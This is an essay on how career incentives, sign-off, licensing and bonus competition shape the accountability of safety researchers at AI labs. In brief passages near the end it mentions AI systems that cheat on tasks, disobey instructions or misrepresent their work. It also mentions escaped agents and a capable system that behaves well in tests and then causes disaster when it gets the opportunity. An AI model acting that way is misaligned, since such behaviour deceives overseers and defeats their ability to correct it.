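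The wider rules can apply to technical staff. They require banks to state which senior manager is responsible for each part of the business. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, about £82,000 over a 2018 computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. The bank's failure involved many people and an outside supplier, but the rules had required TSB to state in advance which manager was responsible.

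In American states, the plans for a bridge or a large building generally need the seal of a licensed engineer who has supervised the design and who accepts responsibility for it by signing. A state board can revoke the license of an engineer who was negligent. In 1981, two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. A late design change had doubled the load on some of the connections, and the engineering firm had approved the drawings without catching the problem. Missouri later revoked the licenses of the two engineers responsible.

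That case shows that a signature can make a person accountable, but also that signing can become a formality. There is little rigorous evidence on how many accidents the requirement prevents. States introduced licensing long ago, alongside building codes and inspections, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs.

Personal records can also make people avoid difficult work. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of heart surgery patients to help patients choose better surgeons and hospitals. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that providers responded by operating on healthier patients, and that sicker patients had worse results. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons knew more about a patient than the adjustment could capture.

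### What could work at an AI lab?

Sign-off would be the easiest to adopt, since a lab could start without a new law. The lab could name one person who must approve each dangerous test and any decision to resume it after an alert. At OpenAI, a named person would have had to approve restarting the tests on July 7, which would have given them a strong reason to ask whether the fixes were good enough.

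Career incentives depend heavily on who signs off on tests and releases. If labs ask safety staff to sign, the record of failures will consist largely of safety researchers' names, while the people who built the dangerous capability keep clean records. Ambitious people might then avoid safety jobs, as surgeons avoided the sickest patients. A lab could require the leader of the capabilities project to sign as well. It would also have to give whoever signs the power to stop the work, or the signature would mainly provide someone to blame.

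Licensing is further off. Most states exempt engineers who work on a manufacturer's own products, and few people in software have wanted a license. The national licensing exam for software engineers drew only 81 candidates before the examiners dropped it in 2019. AI also has nothing like a building code, so a licensing board would struggle to tell negligence from a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

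References modeled on those used by British banks could stop a researcher from hiding a proven breach of safety rules when she moves to another lab. But her old lab would write the reference, and it could describe a critic as careless with secrets, which is roughly what OpenAI said about the safety researchers it fired in October. British banks answer to a regulator with common conduct rules. Unless AI labs had a similar regulator and an independent body to hear appeals, references might hurt critics more reliably than researchers who acted unsafely.

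A public register has the same problem and some others. BrokerCheck depends heavily on customers who know that they lost money and which broker sold them the investment, but a person harmed by an AI system rarely knows who tested it. A register would also cover only the countries that agreed to it, and the people listed could well be harassed online. A regulator could limit it to proven cases of deliberate misconduct, such as falsifying a safety test, but it would then leave out most careless decisions.

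All of these systems could encourage people to hide their mistakes. Suppose a researcher realizes that she left a dangerous test running without proper safeguards. If she reports it, the mark on her record will cost her $150,000 in later pay. If she doesn't, she has a 20% chance of being found out and losing $500,000, which is an average loss of $100,000, so she keeps quiet. Doubling both penalties would not change her mind, because keeping quiet would still cost her less on average than reporting ($200,000 rather than $300,000). She would speak up if reporting cost her less than $100,000, or if the chance of discovery rose above 30%.

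American aviation deals with this by protecting people who report themselves. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to a program run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the regulator learns of the violation another way. An AI lab could make a similar promise to its own staff and reserve lasting marks on a person's record for those who conceal a problem or ignore an order to stop. It could not promise how other labs would treat an admission they heard about, so it would also have to keep the reports confidential, as NASA does by removing names from the reports it receives.

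## Do competition for talent and short horizons weaken the discipline?

A lasting mark on a researcher's record deters her only if later employers see it and she expects to need those employers for years. When labs compete hard for staff, she may be able to leave before anyone connects her with a failure. If AI systems take over AI research, she may not need later employers for long. Competition can also do harm even when nobody changes jobs, because it changes how labs pay their staff.

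### Bidding with bonuses

In *Bonus Culture*, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) modeled people who do two kinds of work. Employers can measure one kind, such as sales or trading profits, and pay a bonus for it. They can't easily measure the other, such as managing risk or helping colleagues, so people do it only because they think they should. At an AI lab, raising a benchmark score might be the first kind of work, and looking for dangers that no benchmark covers might be the second.

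In this model, unlike Holmstrom's, each researcher knows how good she is at the measured work, but employers don't. A lab that wants the ablest people could offer a higher salary, but less able people would apply too. A smaller salary with a big bonus for measured work would appeal mainly to the ablest, who expect to earn more from the bonus. Labs therefore outbid each other with bonuses, which draw effort away from unmeasured work.

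Suppose the lab pays a bonus of *y* for each unit of measured output, and a researcher gets satisfaction worth *v* from each unit of effort on unmeasured work. If her burden of effort follows the formula that Kaarbøe and Olsen used, where γ measures how strongly two tasks compete for her time, she chooses

- effort on measured work = (y − γv) / (1 − γ²)
- effort on unmeasured work = (v − γy) / (1 − γ²)

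A higher bonus increases the first amount and reduces the second. In the example below, a unit of either kind of effort is worth 1 to the lab, and *v* and γ are both 0.5. Talent adds 0.67 units to an able researcher's measured output and 0.50 to a less able one's.

| Able researcher | Labs can see talent | Labs can't see talent and compete freely |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus per unit of measured output | 0.50 | 0.75 |
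| Salary | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Effort on measured work | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Effort on unmeasured work | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Total pay | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| Her well-being, allowing for effort and satisfaction | 1.33 | 1.29 |

Competition halves the researcher's effort on the unmeasured work. She earns more but is slightly worse off because she works so much harder. No lab can go back to the smaller bonus and larger salary by itself, since less able researchers would take that offer too and the lab would lose money on them.

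Too little competition also does harm. A single dominant lab would try to keep able researchers from earning much more than they could elsewhere. But able researchers can pretend to be less able, so the lab cuts the bonus in the contract meant for less able researchers to make it unattractive to them. The less able researchers then put too little effort into measured work. This problem shrinks as moving between employers gets easier, and at some intermediate level of competition everyone's bonus is right. Beyond that level, the bonuses for able researchers grow too large, so welfare rises with competition and then falls. In the example, if one researcher in five is able, the loss from free competition is 16 times the loss from having a single employer.

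These losses fall on the labs and their staff. Large bonuses do more total harm if neglecting the unmeasured work also endangers the public, as it could in AI.

Finance offers some support for the model. Bénabou and Tirole cite a study of two rounds of deregulation in American banking, both of which increased performance pay while fixed pay fell. Sandy Weill, a former head of Citigroup, told the official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis that banks had copied one another for fear of losing staff. He guessed that risk management had become less important at many companies. The evidence on misconduct is weaker. In a survey for a securities law firm, the share of finance workers who thought success might require breaking rules rose by 17 percentage points between 2012 and 2013, to 29%. A culture seldom changes that much in a year, so the survey may not be very reliable.

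The model fits AI labs only partly. Labs poach one another's staff, and Meta's reported offer to Andrew Tulloch depended heavily on bonuses and stock performance. But labs mostly advertise salaries and shares, which reward employees for anything that raises the company's value, including avoiding a scandal. For ordinary staff, the model applies only if promotions and counteroffers follow measured results closely enough to work like a bonus.

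It also applies poorly to stars, because when employers can see who is able, they compete through salaries and leave the bonus at the efficient level. The distortion should be largest for able people whose work is secret or whose papers have many authors. In the model, competition does no harm if researchers are equally able but differ in how much they care about the unmeasured work, so labs that compete for conscientious people are not causing this problem.

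Paying for safety results as well might not restore the balance. In another version of the model, employers can measure both kinds of work, but with noise. Competition then raises both bonuses, but it raises the bonus for the more clearly measured work more, so effort on the noisier work can fall. Safety effort falls if γ is above one-sixth, assuming the noise variances used earlier (0.5 for capabilities results and 9 for safety results), moderate risk aversion, and equal differences in talent for the two kinds of work.

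### Leaving before the risk shows

In *Seeking Alpha*, Acharya, Pagano and Volpin (2013) examined what happens when managers can leave before the risks they have taken come to light. In their model every project lasts two periods. A safe project earns a modest profit, while a risky one earns more at first but later causes a loss unless the manager is good at controlling risk. At the start nobody, including the manager, knows whether she is good at this. Everyone finds out if she stays for both periods, but if she leaves after one, her firm sells the unfinished project and nobody can trace a later loss to her.

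For example, a safe project might earn $1 million and a risky one $1.5 million, followed by a loss of $600,000 if the manager is bad at controlling risk. Half of managers are good at it, and competition pushes their pay up to what they are worth:

| What employers know about the manager | Best project for her | Pay per period |
|---|---|---|
| She is good at controlling risk | Risky | $1.5 million |
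| She is bad at it | Safe | $1.0 million |
| Nothing yet | Risky | $1.2 million |

A manager who stays at one firm long enough for employers to judge her will earn either $1.5 million or $1 million per period after that, or $1.25 million on average. If she keeps changing firms, she gets $1.2 million for certain. A manager who dislikes risk enough will give up the extra $50,000 to avoid being judged. Half of the managers who do this are bad at controlling risk, and they keep causing losses that they would have avoided with safe projects.

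A firm could remove the gamble by promising everyone $1.25 million whatever it learned about them. But rivals would then offer $1.5 million to those who turned out to be good, and the firm would be left overpaying the rest. Acharya and colleagues call each firm an "escape route" for the others' employees.

Managers can also avoid blame for failures without changing jobs. If a project's result depends mainly on something that affects every firm, a failure reveals little about the person who ran it. This may help explain why young fund managers in Chevalier and Ellison's study stayed close to the typical fund. An AI researcher could get similar protection by using the same safeguards as every other lab, since a flaw in them would embarrass the whole industry.

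It's harder to find direct evidence that people change jobs to avoid being judged. Executives do move more than they used to. In a sample of American firms, 70% of top executives between 1940 and 1967 had spent their whole career at one company, compared with 30% between 1990 and 2003. But they may have moved for better pay or a job that suited them better. Studies of whether pay made banks take too much risk before 2008 reached conflicting conclusions, and Acharya and colleagues noted that none of them explicitly examined turnover.

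How well the model fits an AI lab depends on how long a flaw takes to appear. The Hugging Face case lasted about two months, so few people could have changed jobs before it ended. A weakness in an AI model's training or in a lab's security might take years to surface, and by then the person responsible could have changed employers twice.

The assumption that nobody can trace a project to someone who has left is too strong for AI. Labs keep records of who changed which code, and former colleagues talk, but outsiders usually don't see the records or hear the conversations. A researcher may also have a fairly good idea of her own ability, which would change the model's conclusion. Good researchers would stay to prove themselves, and employers would become suspicious of anyone who kept leaving.

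Firms can discourage people from leaving by holding back pay. In the example, a firm that paid nothing until retirement could keep its managers if their careers lasted no more than 12 periods. In a longer career, a manager who turned out to be good would earn enough elsewhere to make up for the pay she forfeited. If the firm had to pay $1 million of each period's earnings immediately, the limit would drop to four periods. AI labs hold back some pay by granting shares that vest over time, but a rival can offer to replace the shares an employee would forfeit.

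Acharya and colleagues also considered taxing people who switch employers and capping pay to stop firms from poaching. Bénabou and Tirole found that a cap on bonuses can work too, unless firms switch to other rewards that still attract mainly able workers. A lab under such a cap might compete for researchers by offering computing power. Labs could not safely agree among themselves to stop poaching, because American competition law treats such agreements as illegal.

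### What a shorter future does to the incentive

Short careers make job-hopping less of a problem in the model of Acharya and colleagues, because the gains from a better offer have less time to add up. In Holmstrom's model they do damage, because the reward for good work comes later. His formula for the strength of the incentive was

β(1 − μ) / (1 − βμ)

where β is the discount factor, μ (higher for noisier results) is the weight employers keep on their old opinion of her, and a result of 1 means efficient effort:

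| β | Incentive when results are fairly clear (μ = 0.5) | Incentive when results are noisy (μ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Short horizons weaken the incentive for noisy work more than for work with clear results, because the rewards for noisy work take longer to arrive. The incentive for work with clear results is 1.7 times as strong as for noisy work when β is 0.9, and 4.6 times as strong when β is 0.2. So if a researcher's safety results are noisier than her capabilities results, a shorter career shifts her toward capabilities, even if employers value both equally.

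A β of 0.2 is extreme, though. Suppose a researcher would count a dollar next year as 95 cents today if she were certain of still having a career, but she thinks there is some chance each year that it will end. To get a β of 0.2, she would have to put that chance at 79% a year. More moderate beliefs have smaller effects:

| When she thinks her career has an even chance of having ended | Incentive, clear results | Incentive, noisy results |
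|---|---|---|
| No risk of an early end | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Within five years | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Within two years | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Within one year | 0.31 | 0.08 |

Expecting only five more years would weaken the incentive for clear work by about a fifth and the incentive for noisy work by half. Behavior may respond less than the formula suggests. Murphy and Gibbons, for example, did not find that chief executives neglected research as their departure approached.

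### Do AI researchers expect short careers?

Some people at the labs worry about replacing themselves. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Many said it was hard to know what their jobs would look like in a few years. One felt they came to work each day "to put myself out of a job", while another was generally very optimistic about the profession. Several expected to spend more time managing AI systems or reviewing the systems' work. The answers were not anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to respond. Anthropic did not publish figures on how long staff expected their careers to last, so we can't use the survey to estimate β.

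For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers at labs and universities. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees expected AI agents to develop gradually from assistants into autonomous AI developers, but disagreed about how soon. Academics were more skeptical than lab staff that explosive growth would follow, so the people most exposed to career concerns at frontier labs may also have the shortest horizons.

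The work has changed a lot since those interviews. In the 2025 survey, more than half of Anthropic's respondents said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work to Claude. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, and OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort per human workday, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in which the median respondent estimated that a recent model let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI.

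This doesn't mean that labs need fewer researchers yet. They have been hiring quickly, and a researcher who produces four times as much may be worth more to her employer. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that automation could reduce the need for human researchers, but that depends partly on whether people remain better at deciding what to do with the extra code.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of that advantage in October. The study gave 20 AI models and 24 human experts eight research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each participant designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code. Everyone had 40 hours on one powerful chip. The study then compared the computing time that a model and the best expert on each task needed to reach the same score.

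Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 2.3 times the experts' efficiency, though the size of its lead is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, was doubling more slowly, about every 15 months.

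The tasks were small and easy to score, and the models did not have to choose which problems were worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. Models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck. Among 540 of the models' submissions, none contained a component new to the research literature, but none of the experts' submissions did either, so this is weak evidence of a human advantage.

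Full automation of AI R&D would need more capable and reliable systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that AI systems still sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work. GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. The same paper still argues that the possibility of full automation within a few years should be taken seriously. A researcher who agrees might reasonably see a 50% chance of her career ending within five years, but she would have little reason to put the chance that high for the next twelve months.

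Epoch AI expects top researchers' pay to rise. If research comes to mean managing many AI systems, people with deep intuition and years of management experience could become much more productive. More people will also use AI, and use it more, which strengthens the superstar effect. In that case, even $100 million a year might not be enough to hire the best researchers.

This could make up for a shorter horizon. If β falls from 0.9 to 0.5 while the value of each unit of reputation triples, the incentive for clear work rises from 0.82 to 1.0. But only researchers who might end up directing many AI systems would benefit. The prediction also assumes that people remain better than AI at choosing experiments, and Jaffe and Sherburn's results, which came out five months later, cast some doubt on that. People may keep their advantage longer in choosing problems, or in noticing that an AI system has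 cheated. An advantage in noticing cheating would make a safety record more valuable.

### Researchers who are already rich

Past earnings can also weaken the incentive, because most people care less about an extra dollar as they get richer. In a common model, well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth. Losing $1 million of future pay would then hurt a researcher who would otherwise have $3 million about 12 times as much as one who would otherwise have $30 million. The threat of losing the same job offer over a careless act would therefore matter far less to the richer researcher.

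Good alternative jobs have a similar effect. Acharya and colleagues cite a model by Axelson and Bond in which the most talented workers may be "too hard to manage" because they have so many other options that they don't fear dismissal. Many leading AI researchers are both rich and in demand.

Wealth does not necessarily make a researcher less careful, because it also weakens any financial pressure to rush a release. Rich researchers may still care a lot about their colleagues' respect or having enough computing power to test their ideas. Employers would then have to influence them with rewards other than money.

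### A failure that leaves no employers

Career concerns don't deter researchers from risking a catastrophe that would end the job market. If an AI system killed most people or permanently took control from them, no employer would be left to turn down a researcher who had skipped a safety test. She would lose her future pay and probably her life, but so would even the most careful researcher.

Her own survival still gives her a reason to be careful, but only a weak one if many other people also affect the risk. Suppose skipping the test raises the chance of catastrophe by one in a million. If she values her own life and career at $20 million, her expected loss is $20. A bonus of a few hundred dollars for finishing early would outweigh that loss, even though the expected death toll, in a world of eight billion people, would be about 8,000.

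The job market could even favor people who take such risks. Suppose a shortcut saves a lab several months but has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that nobody survives. Employers can compare researchers' records only if the catastrophe didn't happen, and then the researcher who took the shortcut looks faster than the one who refused. The risky projects in Acharya and colleagues' model also look better than the safe ones until the loss arrives. But in the model the loss eventually reveals which employees were bad at controlling risk, if they stay, whereas no employer would be left to learn from the catastrophe.

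One reply is that a team careless enough to cause a catastrophe would probably have smaller failures first, such as leaks, escaped agents or embarrassing releases. These could ruin its members' reputations in time to keep them away from the most dangerous work. The Hugging Face break-in was a failure of this kind.

For this to work, minor failures have to be frequent enough. If a careless team has a 20% chance of one each year and a careful team has a 5% chance, a single failure raises the probability that a team is careless from 50% to 80%. But a careless team has a 51% chance of getting through three years without one. Counting near misses would help. If careless teams averaged two a year and careful teams one every two years, only about 14% of careless teams would get through a year without one. But employers would have to learn about the near misses, and confidential reporting, which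 encourages people to admit mistakes, would keep the names of those involved from them.

The minor failures also have to come from the same faults as the catastrophe. A team that often leaves its servers exposed might be equally careless with a dangerous model. But a highly capable system might behave well in every test and in ordinary use, then cause a disaster once it had the opportunity, and its builders would have excellent records until then.

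Finally, employers have to connect each failure with a person, which they can barely do from the public reports on the Hugging Face break-in. Automation is likely to make this harder. When AI agents do several days of work for each day a researcher works, she may never have seen the step that went wrong. An engineer interviewed by Anthropic expected to take responsibility one day for the work of "1, 5, or 100 Claudes". That responsibility would affect the engineer's career only if the lab recorded who gave each agent its task, who approved its access and who was supposed to be watching it.
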